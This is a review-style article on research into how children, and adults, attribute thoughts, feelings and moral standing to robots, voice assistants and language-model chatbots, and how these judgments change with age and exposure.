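# How early intuitions about machine minds bear on public judgments of AI risk and rights

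## What does it mean to see a mind in a machine?

Mind attribution is the judgment that something has mental states, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions, whether or not it has them. People constantly make this judgment about one another, and they extend it to pets, gods and machines that talk or move by themselves. Children do so readily, and they now have many more machines to judge, including robot vacuum cleaners, chatbots and voice assistants (speech-operated programs such as Amazon Alexa, which mostly gave short scripted answers before 2023). *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies, all published since 2022, of under-18s using chatbots built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT. These early judgments matter for public policy if they shape what people want done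 about AI once they are old enough to vote.

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Nao, a small humanoid robot. One question was whether it was okay to yell at each device. Two 10-year-olds said no, for very different reasons. One explained that "the robot will actually feel really sad". This answer implies that the machine hears the shouting, that the shouting makes it feel bad, and that making it feel bad wrongs the machine itself. A child who believes all of this gives the machine moral standing, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake and can be wronged. The other child worried that "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly". In this answer the device also picks up sound, but it feels nothing, and only its owner would have a complaint.

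A child who answers "not okay" has therefore not necessarily seen a mind. Flanagan raises the same doubt in the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter than Roomba, But Say Both Deserve Kindness*, saying that children may object to hitting a device because hitting is wrong or because the device belongs to somebody. Anthropomorphism is broader than mind attribution and covers attributing any human characteristic, mental or bodily, to something that is not human. A family that gives its vacuum cleaner a name and stick-on eyes is anthropomorphising it, but may still be sure that it feels nothing.

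### Agency and experience

For a long time, researchers treated mind as a single quantity that things had more or less of. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested that assumption in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* with an online survey about 13 characters: seven living humans ranging from a fetus to the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet picks up social signals and responds with its gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and judged which of the two had more of it. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

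They then averaged the answers to give every character a score on each capacity, and checked which capacities rose and fell together across the characters. If the characters that rank high for hunger also rank high for fear, hunger and fear probably belong on one scale. Principal components analysis, a method for finding the smallest set of scales that reproduces such correlations, yielded two. The researchers named them experience, the perceived capacity to feel (for example pain, fear, hunger or joy), and agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan, remember and choose. Hunger falls almost entirely under experience, with a loading (its correlation with the scale) of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency. Self-control has loadings of 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency, while thought loads almost equally on both.

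Experience accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8 percent. This suggests that for most characters the capacities rise and fall together, and that the case for two dimensions depends on the few characters rated high on one and low on the other. Respondents rated the infant high on experience and low on agency, and God the reverse. The robot Kismet was another such case. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes it as between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about level with a dead person on experience. Kismet's ratings also varied a little with the respondent's politics. Republicans gave it less agency than Democrats did, though Gray and colleagues found 23 significant differences in 234 comparisons of this sort, and chance alone would produce about 12.

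The distinction is useful because it is linked with morality. Gray and colleagues also asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, and which it would be more painful to harm. Deserving punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Philosophers call a being that can do right or wrong a moral agent, and a being to whom others can do right or wrong a moral patient. In Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray relates the findings to law, saying that people are inclined to grant something rights if they see experience in it and to hold it responsible if they see agency in it. People could then blame a machine with Kismet's profile without much minding if it came to harm.

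That inference needs some care, because the correlations come from only 13 characters, and Kismet was the only machine among them. Ladak and colleagues tested the link on more machines by asking 975 US adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Across the AI systems, ratings of mind and morality were correlated, but the rankings differed. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, ranked highest for agency but fairly low for moral agency. Participants held a self-driving Tesla more responsible for harm than any other AI system, and about as responsible as a chimpanzee. They may also have been thinking about how much damage a car can do.

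### Body, heart and mind

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) objected that most readers had misunderstood what the 2007 survey measured. Its participants compared pairs of characters, such as a robot and a baby, on a single capacity, such as joy. Their answers showed how they sorted characters, but little about which mental capacities they thought belonged together. Weisman and colleagues instead showed each participant a picture of one entity and asked them to rate it on 40 capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). The early studies used a beetle and a robot, because people disagree about both, and a later one used 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

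Factor analysis, a close relative of the method used in 2007, now gave three clusters, and gave them again in each of the four studies:

- Body: hunger, pain, tiredness, fear.
- Heart: embarrassment, pride, guilt, love, telling right from wrong, self-restraint.
- Mind: seeing, hearing, remembering, communicating, making choices, working toward a goal.

Each cluster mixes experience with agency. For example, participants who thought an entity could see also tended to think it could choose, although seeing is a form of experience and choosing is a form of agency. When the comparison was between a beetle and a robot, the capacity to do computations had a strong negative association with the body cluster, as people assumed that an entity that could calculate did not get hungry.

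The three-part model describes robots differently from the older account, in which they have moderate agency and almost no experience. Weisman and colleagues found that participants readily agreed that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences of a kind. But participants denied that it has free will or can tell right from wrong, which most people would require of anything they blame. "Agency" in a machine may therefore mean perceiving and pursuing goals, without the moral understanding that usually comes with it in adults.

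Which model is right depends on the task. Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 procedure with 248 adults and got two dimensions much like the original ones. They then used the same pairwise comparisons with their own list of 40 capacities and 549 adults, and again got two. The longer list made no difference; comparing characters produces agency and experience, while rating capacities produces body, heart and mind. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a study of how US adults think about infants and children, reports a divide between bodily sensation and cognition in every version of the analysis, but the emotional capacities split in a new way, into social connection and negative feelings such as distress. The distinction between bodily sensation and thinking therefore looks robust, while the place of emotion seems to vary with what researchers ask about.

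Machines are also hardest to place on emotion. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 US adults without AI expertise to rate large language models on 40 capacities, from 1 to 7. The average was 4.68 for the mind items, 2.63 for heart and 1.66 for body. Children may not separate mind, heart and body as adults do until fairly late. In later work, Weisman, Dweck and Markman found that US children made this distinction by ages seven to nine, so a four-year-old who calls a robot sad may have a less divided idea of mental life than a nine-year-old who uses the same word.

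### What people believe and what is true

All of these figures describe the people doing the rating. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, most participants first watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines that predict words, as tools, or as companions to talk to. The rest watched no video. Although everyone rated the same language models, people who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 3.37 across all 40 capacities, compared with 2.89 among those who watched no video.

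The point matters most for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Ladak and colleagues cite a US survey in which 10 percent of respondents thought ChatGPT was sentient. That finding describes what Americans believe, whether or not ChatGPT is sentient. Researchers can likewise study how children come to think that a smart speaker has feelings without first settling whether the children are mistaken.

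### How researchers score a child's answer

Young children cannot place a robot on a seven-point scale of consciousness, so interviewers ask in two steps. Flanagan and colleagues first asked, for instance, whether Roomba has feelings, like happy and sad. They scored a no as 0. If a child said yes, they asked how much, and scored the answer 1 for a little bit, 2 for a medium amount and 3 for a lot. They then averaged the scores for related questions. Roomba's score for having a mind combined two questions, whether it thinks and whether it knows good from bad. A child who said that Roomba thinks a medium amount (2) and does not know good from bad (0) would get a score of 1.

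On average, the children gave Roomba a mind score of 0.66, Alexa 1.06 and Nao 1.19. The Duke institute's account says children gave Alexa "high marks" for mental and emotional abilities, which is fair in comparison with Roomba, but 1.06 on this scale means roughly "a little bit". The scores also rest on slightly different questions, because the capacities clustered differently for each device. Getting upset, for example, counted toward Alexa's mind score but not Roomba's. Small children also tend to say yes to adults' questions. Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could account for some of the mind that the youngest children appear to see, which matters for their finding that such beliefs weaken with age.

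Vignettes, short made-up situations, reveal judgments that a direct question would miss. In one, somebody has programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and Roomba is cleaning the bedroom. Researchers ask whether Roomba did this on purpose or by accident, and whether it had to or could choose to do something else. Together the answers measure perceived intent, the judgment that a machine did something on purpose and could have done otherwise. The researchers point out that the wording is ambiguous, because an older child may take "on purpose" to mean "as designed".

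A vignette can also tell participants what kind of mind a machine has. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 6- to 9-year-olds four Nao robots that looked the same except for colour, and described the three-part model in children's words. One robot could remember things and make choices, one could feel love, one could get hungry, and one could do none of this. This design can show what follows from believing that a robot has a certain kind of mind, but not whether a child would have seen that mind unprompted.

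Researchers can check what children say against how they behave, and with infants, behaviour is the only evidence. Flanagan and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds were more likely to follow a robot's gaze after watching the robot respond to other people. More recently, researchers have also recorded brain activity. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), children who most firmly believed that a chatbot could see or hear had more activity in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex when they talked to it alone, and less when a parent joined in. This region is associated with thinking about other minds. Such evidence suggests that children treat the chatbot as a social partner, but does not show what, if anything, they think it feels.

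A child who says a robot has a mind may not mean it literally. Severson and Carlson (2010) ask whether people believe what they imagine about robots or only pretend to, as a child does with a doll at a tea party. Their question bears on the new ontological category hypothesis, which proposes that children who grow up with social machines class them as neither living things nor mere objects. Interviews are not always designed to detect such a category. When Flanagan and colleagues asked children whether each of three devices was more like a person or a computer, the ratings for all three were closer to a computer, with Nao the least so, but the children had no way to answer "neither".

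### Three separate claims

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The simplest is that children (here, up to about age 11) hold these intuitions. Interviews and experiments with children can establish this claim, and they have documented it well despite problems with scoring.

Researchers have hardly tested whether early intuitions about machine minds last into adulthood. The direct test would be to question the same people at six and again at twenty-six, but the first children to grow up with smart speakers are only now approaching adulthood. Comparing today's six-year-olds with today's adults is quicker but much less informative, because the two groups differ in age, in exposure (how much contact a person has had with robots, voice assistants or chatbots) and in decade of birth. A gap between them could reflect people growing out of a belief, or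 it could be a cohort effect, a difference between people born at different times that stays with them as they age.

The most ambitious claim is that early intuitions about machine minds affect adults' views on whether to blame AI, whether the law should protect or restrict it, and how far to trust it. The amount of trust matters less than trust calibration, which is how well people's reliance on a source for a kind of question matches its reliability on that kind. The evidence comes from surveys and experiments with adults, so even a strong link between seeing feelings in AI and wanting to protect it would not show that the belief dates from childhood. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, adults who had just watched the companion video credited language models with more mental capacity than adults in the other groups did, a difference that had arisen within minutes.

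## What kinds of mind do children see in robots and voice assistants, and how does this change with age?

Children attribute different kinds of mind to different machines, and younger children attribute more mind to all of them. The fullest evidence comes from Flanagan and colleagues, whose 127 interviewees included 15 to 19 children of each age from 4 to 11. They recruited the children in a small city in the northeastern United States. About three quarters were white, and 91 percent had a main caregiver with a college degree, so the findings may not hold for children elsewhere.

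Each child watched three videos of about 20 seconds. Roomba crossed a bedroom carpet and turned when it met furniture, Alexa answered a man's questions, and Nao recited lines from a film while gesturing. After each video, the interviewer called the machine a robot, explained what it does, and asked 13 questions about its capacities and how people should treat it. About 82 percent of the children already knew Alexa and 69 percent knew Roomba, but only 11 percent knew Nao. Any difference between their answers about Nao and about the household machines may therefore reflect Nao's novelty as well as its human shape.

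### Three clusters of belief

Factor analysis of the answers about all three machines gave three clusters, which the researchers named experience, mind and moral treatment. The "mind" cluster mostly covers thinking, choosing and knowing good from bad.

| Cluster | Main questions | How the machines compared | Fall per year of age (0 to 3 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Hunger, pain, being tickled, fear, getting upset, having feelings | Nao above Alexa and Roomba | 0.18 to 0.25 |
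| Mind | Thinking, knowing good from bad, choosing to move or talk, having feelings | Nao and Alexa about level, Roomba lower | 0.16 |
| Moral treatment | Whether it is okay to hit it or yell at it | All three about level | 0.14 |

Having feelings appears twice because it was associated with both experience and mind. The clusters account for about half of the variation in the answers. The rest may come from children's views about single capacities that fit no cluster, or from inconsistent answers.

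Alexa has no face or limbs and cannot move, yet the children gave it about as much mind as the humanoid Nao. A statistical test confirmed that the two scores were within half a point of each other, though that is a wide margin when both averages are close to 1. Nao scored higher on experience than Alexa (by 0.49 standard deviations) and Roomba (by 0.57), both moderate differences, while Alexa and Roomba did not differ reliably. Children apparently needed only a voice that answers questions to infer thinking, but they were more willing to attribute pain and hunger to a machine with a body like their own.

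### Alexa's feelings and Roomba's

When the researchers analyzed each machine separately, the clusters shifted. For Roomba, the question about feelings loaded at 0.63 on experience and 0.40 on mind, so children who said Roomba had feelings also tended to say it could feel hunger and pain. For Alexa, the same question loaded more on mind (0.54) than on experience (0.39). The gap was wider for the question about getting upset, which for Alexa loaded at 0.75 on mind and 0.29 on experience. Children seem to think of Roomba's feelings as something like a bodily reaction, and of Alexa's as something closer to a thought.

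Children's beliefs about choice followed a similar pattern. They linked Roomba's choosing to move mainly with bodily sensations, but linked Nao's choosing to move or talk with thinking, as people do when they reason about one another. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that children fit their beliefs to what each machine does and have no single theory of robots. The researchers compare Alexa with other bodiless agents to which children readily attribute thoughts, such as God, spirits and the dead. Belief in minds without bodies is common in childhood, and children's beliefs about Alexa may simply be another example.

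Loadings show which answers go together, not how many children gave them. Duke University's *Roomba your pet and Alexa your friend* calls Roomba "the hungry disc" in a subheading, but Roomba's average experience score was 0.35, well short of "a little bit". The few children who said Roomba had feelings also tended to say it could get hungry. The analysis was exploratory, with 127 children and some small gaps between loadings, so the contrast between Alexa and Roomba needs to be replicated with a new group of children.

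### How the answers change with age

The small yearly declines add up over childhood. If mind scores fall in a straight line, an average four-year-old would give Alexa about 1.6 and an average eleven-year-old about 0.5, halfway between "no" and "a little bit". After allowing for the type of machine, age accounted for 39 percent of the remaining variation in scores for experience, 21 percent for mind and 13 percent for moral treatment, so objections to hitting or yelling at the machines depended least on age.

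Ratings of experience fell fastest with age for Nao. Children may become especially sceptical about humanoid robots, or Nao's ratings may simply have had further to fall, since scores cannot go below zero and children of seven or eight already gave Roomba almost nothing.

The children saw all three machines as more like a computer than a person, and this did not reliably change with age. A four-year-old who says that Alexa gets upset has not mistaken it for a human. But children's idea of what a computer-like thing can do seems to change as they get older.

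The results support the claim that children hold these intuitions, but each child took part only once, so part of the decline could be a cohort effect. Flanagan and colleagues found no link between children's answers and the number of types of technology they had used, although that is a crude measure of exposure.

### Other robots and other speakers

A study in Italy found the same decline with a different questionnaire. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) showed children aged 5, 7 and 9 a picture of a person and a picture of one of two robots. Of the 144 children in the analysis, half saw Nao and half saw Robovie, which has wheels instead of legs and has no hands. The children answered 25 yes-or-no questions in five categories: perceiving, emotions, intentions and desires, imagining, and knowing. Each category was scored from 0 to 5.

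On average, the children scored the person at 4.6 and the robots at 2.7. Five-year-olds scored the robots 0.44 points higher than seven-year-olds did and 0.62 points higher than nine-year-olds did. The difference between seven- and nine-year-olds was small and unreliable, which suggests that much of the change happens around the start of school.

Small children tend to say yes, but a general habit of agreeing cannot explain these results, because it would have raised five-year-olds' ratings of both the robots and the person. Five-year-olds credited the robots with more than older children did, but credited the person with about half a point less. Flanagan and colleagues' results also suggest that the habit does not explain the decline, because their questions about treatment offered a choice between "okay" and "not okay", and the answers still changed with age.

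Despite the general decline with age, five-year-olds gave Nao lower scores for emotion than older children did, because they often denied that it could feel negative emotions such as anger, sadness and fear. Manzi and colleagues suggest that the five-year-olds saw Nao as a good playmate that could only be in a good mood. Older children also distinguished more between the two robots. Five-year-olds rated Nao above Robovie only for perceiving and knowing, while older children rated it higher for everything except imagination.

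This is hard to reconcile with the American findings. In Italy, looking more human made a greater difference as children got older. In the United States, children attributed more experience to Nao than to the household machines, but this gap shrank with age. The methods may explain the conflict, since the Italian children compared humanoids in still pictures and the American children compared a humanoid with appliances on video. It is safer to conclude that younger children attribute more mind to machines overall than that age has the same effect on every machine or capacity.

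For voice assistants, the main earlier source is *Children's mental, social, and moral attributions toward a familiar digital voice assistant* (2021), by Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch. Flanagan and colleagues cite it as evidence that children generally consider voice assistants smart and friendly, and that younger children are more willing to give them moral standing. Digital Wellness Lab's *Pulse Report* (2024) cites it for the finding that children say a voice assistant can be a friend. An age difference also appears with an unfamiliar device, where older children's restraint cannot come from having seen that device fail. In *Is the Device Always Right?*, Girouard (2021) introduced children to a new voice assistant, and those aged four and five gave it more human-like characteristics than those aged seven and eight.

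Some children are still not fully sceptical by the end of primary school. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) asked children aged 6 to 11 in Scotland whether Alexa thinks, whether it has feelings, and whether a replacement would still remember them. Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings* reports that a fair share of them said such assistants could or "maybe" could think for themselves. The American interviews did not offer "maybe" as an answer, so they may have made children sound more certain than they were.

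### Do two speakers have two minds?

Asking children whether a machine thinks does not reveal how they believe its thinking works. To study this, Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, used the false-belief task, a standard test of whether a child understands that somebody can believe something untrue. In the classic version, a doll called Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, someone moves the ball to a box, and the child predicts where Sally will look. A child who says "the basket" has distinguished what Sally believes from what is true.

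The new version used two smart speakers, both called Paisia. In an office, a man named Scotty tells one that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then goes to the dining room and tells the other that his favourite is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". He returns to the office and asks the first speaker to play his favourite song, and the video stops before it responds. Other participants saw the same script with two women, also both called Paisia, in place of the speakers.

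If the two Paisias are people, the woman in the office has heard nothing new and should still play the first song. If they are connected speakers in one home, they can draw on the same stored information, so the one in the office may well play the second. Most of the 57 adults chose the first song for the women and the second for the speakers. Owning several connected speakers made no detectable difference to their answers.

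The researchers then tested 131 children aged 3 to 8, who did not make this distinction. By about age five, they expected the two speakers to hold separate beliefs, as two people would. Among the oldest children, answers about the speakers began to differ depending on whether the family owned connected devices, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

Dietz and colleagues infer that children first make sense of conversational machines by using what they know about people. The finding fits that account, but children could give the same answer without seeing a mind in the speaker. They could, for example, think of the two speakers as notebooks, each containing whatever somebody last wrote in it. The task clearly shows that children up to eight do not expect devices to share information, but it is weaker evidence that they think each device has beliefs.

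### Chatbots that converse freely

Most of this evidence concerns machines with a limited range of replies. A chatbot built on a large language model can follow a child's story, ask about it and continue it, so there is reason to expect that children will attribute a mind to it more strongly, and perhaps that these attributions will decline at a later age.

Young children attribute high levels of mental ability to machines. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, 23 American children aged five and six made up stories with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and appeared on screen as a red panda called Fluffo. They then answered the questionnaire that Manzi and colleagues had used, once about Fluffo and once about a parent. Out of 5, Fluffo scored 4.4 for knowing, 4.0 for perceiving, 3.7 for imagining and 3.6 for emotions. The parents scored between 4.6 and 5.0. The Italian children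 had seen imagination as almost uniquely human, but the American children evidently found a partner that invents stories imaginative.

Comparing these figures with the Italian average of 2.7 for robots would exaggerate the effect of free conversation. That average includes older children, who had only looked at pictures. The researchers had also introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, and the children could ask about its favourite food. Some may have been describing the red panda in the story rather than the program that supplied its words.

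Children still tell a chatbot from a person. In *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* (2025), 119 children aged four to eight created stories with an AI agent that spoke through a speaker, with a person in the room, or with a hidden person whose voice came through a speaker. The children clearly distinguished the AI from the visible person, both in how they communicated and in how they perceived their partner. The hidden person is a useful control because a chatbot is both artificial and out of sight, unlike an ordinary playmate.

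It is not known whether children attribute mental states to chatbots less as they get older. The study of Fluffo found no link with age, but this means little because the group was small and all the children were between 60 and 80 months old. Reviews cannot yet answer the question either. Of the 35 studies Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, only three were purely quantitative, few included children under six, and few followed children over time. They report that children of all ages, from preschool to adolescence, describe chatbots as friends or parental figures, while romantic attachment appears only in adolescents. But their review does not show how common these relationships are at each age, so it cannot show whether friendship with a chatbot becomes rarer as children grow up. Calling a chatbot a friend is also weaker evidence that a child sees a mind in it than saying that it can feel.

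Adults' views suggest how children's views might develop. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT higher on thinking than infants, animals and robots, though not higher than human adults. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots. If today's children end up with similar views, their belief that chatbots feel should weaken with age, but their belief that chatbots think may weaken little or not at all. The parallel declines in mind and experience that Flanagan and colleagues found may be specific to machines with limited abilities.

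### Why older children see less mind

The oldest explanation comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who argued in 1929 that young children attribute consciousness to objects, a tendency known as animism. According to Manzi and colleagues' summary of the theory, animism is typical of children under six and fades at around nine. On this view, young children treat a robot as aware, as they do the moon or a rolling stone, until they learn what living things are. To support a general change of this kind, Flanagan and colleagues cite research in which older children also attributed fewer human-like capacities to animals and spiritual beings.

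Animism explains the direction of the change better than its details. Even the youngest children in these studies made many distinctions. Five-year-olds rated people above robots, four-year-olds placed Alexa nearer to a computer than to a person, and children in general attributed more mind to Alexa than to Roomba. A child who failed to separate living from non-living things would have no reason to draw these distinctions. The theory also does not predict that older children will attribute more negative emotion to Nao than five-year-olds do.

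Another explanation is that children increasingly favour human beings as they grow older, seeing them as more sophisticated and valuable than anything else. Flanagan and colleagues draw on work by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, whose *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* reports three studies with a total of 415 participants. A growing preference for humans would explain why older children rate both animals and machines lower relative to people, and why the gap between person and robot was wider among the older Italian children. But that gap was wider partly because the older children gave the person higher scores, and five-year-olds may have scored the person lower because they understood questions about mental states less well. The American interviews can't be used to test this explanation because they did not ask children to rate a human or an animal.

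Children also learn how machines work. One seven-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that Roomba cannot choose to move because "basically it has to move no matter what". A six-year-old concluded from a failed conversation that Alexa cannot get upset: "I tried it before but she's like 'I'm not sure about that.'" By around eight, children began to see that programming limits what a machine can do. In an earlier experiment by Chernyak and Gary, children aged five and seven attributed more emotion and physical sensation to a robot dog that moved by itself than to one that a person operated by remote control, which suggests that beliefs about who controls a machine affect whether children think it can feel.

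This explanation has the advantage of being specific to machines, but the knowledge involved cannot be very technical. At eight, when attributions of mind have already fallen considerably, the children tested by Dietz and colleagues still did not expect two speakers to share information. A rough idea that machines do what people set them up to do may be enough. Failures may also not always reduce the mind that children see. Adults attribute more human qualities to robots that break social rules, for example by cheating, but not to machines that make technical errors such as typos. Nobody has established whether children react the same way.

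Growing skill at reasoning about minds is unlikely to explain on its own why children attribute less of a mind to machines as they get older. Garmon, Sweezy and Severson (2026), in *People, Robots, and Dolls*, examined how this skill relates to children's judgments of a human, a robot and a doll. They report that better false-belief understanding increased attributions of mental states when children were motivated to share true beliefs. If that result is general, children's improving grasp of false belief should raise their ratings of machines, so something else must be lowering them.

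All of these explanations may be partly right. To separate them, researchers would need to question the same children over several years about a person, a dog, a doll, a familiar machine and an unfamiliar one, and to measure what each child knows about programming. If children are outgrowing animism, their ratings of the doll and both machines should fall at about the same age, whatever they know about computers. If a preference for humans is responsible, ratings of the dog should fall too, even though it is alive and feels pain. If knowledge of programming matters most, ratings of the machines should fall soonest among the children who understand programming best, while ratings of the dog and the doll should stay the same.

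Part of the comparison could come from Nelder and colleagues (2026), who are studying what children, adolescents and adults in 33 communities believe about animals' thoughts and feelings. If people attributed less thought and feeling to animals as they grew older in some communities but not in others, the decline would be hard to explain as an automatic stage of mental growth.

An experiment could test the role of programming more directly by teaching a random half of a group of six-year-olds to program a simple robot, then asking all the children what the robot thinks and feels. Researchers should repeat the test with a chatbot. The seven-year-old's argument about Roomba works because the vacuum cleaner visibly follows instructions, and children may find it harder to apply to a machine that gives a different answer each time.

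## Does living with talking machines change what children believe about them?

Older children may see less mind in machines because they have learned how machines work. If so, children who live with talking machines, or take lessons about them, should become sceptical sooner. But daily contact could give children a lasting new idea of what kind of thing a machine is. Neither prediction has much support so far. Children with a lot of exposure answer much like other children, and explaining what a robot lacks changes some of children's beliefs but not others.

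### A mistake or a new category?

Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022), in *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life*, contrast two ways of interpreting children's mixed answers about machines. On one view, a child who says that Alexa gets upset is simply mistaken. Children's ideas should become more accurate as they grow older and learn that people program such devices, and exposure and teaching should speed this up.

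The other view is the new ontological category hypothesis, which the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues defended in *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011). Ontological categories are the broadest classes into which people sort things, such as living and non-living. According to the hypothesis, children who grow up with social machines put them in a separate class of things that can think, and perhaps feel, without being alive. If so, the children's answers would seem confused only to adults who sort everything as either living or non-living.

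The idea goes back to the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who began studying children and computers before most homes had a computer. Bernstein (2006), in *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life*, recounts Turkle's argument that children could understand a wind-up car from its gears and springs, but could not see how electronic toys worked and so turned to psychological explanations. One child who kept losing to an electronic game accused it of cheating. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes how 60 children aged 8 to 13 later met two humanoid robots that were meant to seem to have states of mind.

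Turkle also argued that children's ideas about computers are "prefiguring new positions for the computer culture to come" and do not simply filter down from adults. If she is right, what children believe about AI today is an early sign of what adults will believe later.

On both views, children who know machines well will call them clever, since machines do calculate and store information. The views differ on feelings. If exposure corrects a mistake, children with more exposure should attribute fewer feelings to machines. If children are forming a new category, they should keep attributing some feelings or social life to machines they know are not alive, even when they are older.

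Severson and Carlson set further conditions for accepting the hypothesis. Children must mean what they say, not just be pretending, and those who grow up with more sophisticated robots should think about them differently from earlier generations. The evidence on whether the beliefs persist is mixed. Attributions of mind fall between the ages of 4 and 11, but Severson and Carlson cite a study in which 74 percent of children aged 7 to 15 who met a robot dog said it could have feelings, with no significant difference between age groups. Much of the decline may happen before age 7, or children may find a robot dog they can touch more convincing than a machine on video.

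Children's answers cut across the usual categories, and this is the easiest point to show. In Bernstein's study, 25 of 60 children said that a humanoid robot was alive, and over 95 percent of the children who called a robot alive also said that it was made in a factory. But Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, doubts that robots are exceptional in this way. Plants, germs and spirits also don't fit neatly into the categories of animate beings or inanimate objects, and people reasoned about them long before robots existed. On this argument, mixed answers may show only that the line between the categories was never sharp. The hypothesis therefore needs evidence that growing up with machines changes how children think. Festerling and colleagues reason that if it does, children of the same generation should also differ according to how much exposure they have had.

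### Children who know about robots

Bernstein tested this idea with 60 children aged four to seven at the Children's Museum of Pittsburgh. In 2008, Bernstein and Kevin Crowley published a journal article reporting on a sample of the same size and ages. The children played a kind of bingo with pictures of a person, a cat, a plant, a doll, a computer, a calculator, a humanoid robot and a wheeled rover. When the interviewer asked which things could learn, for example, the child put a penny on every picture that fitted. Parents reported which robot books, videos and toys the child had at home, and whether the child had built a robot or visited an exhibition about them. Each item earned a point, and Bernstein put the 34 children with up to two points in a low-exposure group and the other 26 in a high-exposure one.

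The high-exposure children credited the humanoid robot with an average of 3.5 out of five intelligent capacities (calculating, learning, remembering, planning and thinking), compared with 2.5 in the low-exposure group. They rated the robot about as intelligent as the cat, while low-exposure children rated it less intelligent than the cat. The high-exposure children did not give the robot more biological traits than the low-exposure children did.

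Bernstein concludes that exposure helps children to separate intelligence from life. Low-exposure children who thought the robot was alive attributed an average of 3.58 intelligent capacities to it, compared with 1.86 among those who thought it was not alive. In the high-exposure group the figures were 4.08 and 3.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this does not show that the two groups differed, and when Bernstein analyzed them together, she found no reliable sign that the link between seeing the robot as alive and seeing it as intelligent was weaker among high-exposure children.

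The thesis also fits poorly with a later summary by Severson and Carlson, who say, citing the 2008 article, that children with more exposure were less likely to judge a robot alive. In the thesis, half of the high-exposure children (13 of 26) called the humanoid alive, compared with about a third of the low-exposure children (12 of 34). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if exposure simply corrected the belief that robots are alive.

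The high-exposure group was also mostly boys (21 of 26), while the low-exposure group was mostly girls (24 of 34). Bernstein's results could reflect differences between boys and girls, or a prior interest in robots that led some children to collect books and toys about them. Some survey questions were about films such as *Star Wars*, from which a child could learn that robots are clever without learning anything about how real ones work.

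Bernstein compared the two groups on intelligence and biology but not on feelings, where the rival predictions differ most. According to Festerling and colleagues, the 2008 article found that children with more exposure relied more on psychology, and less on intelligence, to tell robots from living things. That finding would fit the correction view, because these children would have learned that a robot can be clever without having feelings. It could also fit the new category hypothesis, which expects children to distinguish robots from living things.

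### Growing up with voice assistants

Festerling and colleagues adapted the bingo game for an online survey of 143 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 7 to 11. The children saw nine kinds of entity and, for each of 15 attributes, ticked the ones they thought had it. Five attributes concerned biology, such as growing and dying, and five concerned intelligence. The other five, which the researchers called psychology, were feeling happy or sad, sensing how somebody feels, feeling pain, feeling bad about doing wrong, and making a decision. The table gives average scores out of five for six of the entities.

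| Entity | Biology | Intelligence | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.83 |
| Cats | 3.32 | 1.07 | 2.48 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Voice assistants | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Desktop computers | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.46 |
| Dolls | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

On average, children aged 7 to 11 saw voice assistants as fairly intelligent but not alive, with little capacity to feel. They rated assistants more intelligent than cats but gave them less than a third of the cats' psychology score.

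The researchers scored each child's exposure to voice assistants from 0 to 7, based on parents' answers about whether the child used one, how often, whether there was one at home or in the child's bedroom, and whether the child knew of them through friends, family or the media. Exposure had almost no relation to how children saw humans, cats and plants, or to how much biology or intelligence they attributed to technology. It correlated only with how much psychology they attributed to technology. That correlation was 0.17, which means exposure accounted for about 3 percent of the variation.

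Children with more exposure attributed slightly more psychology to machines, which fits poorly with the correction view. But the researchers examined six such correlations, and even if exposure made no difference, six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

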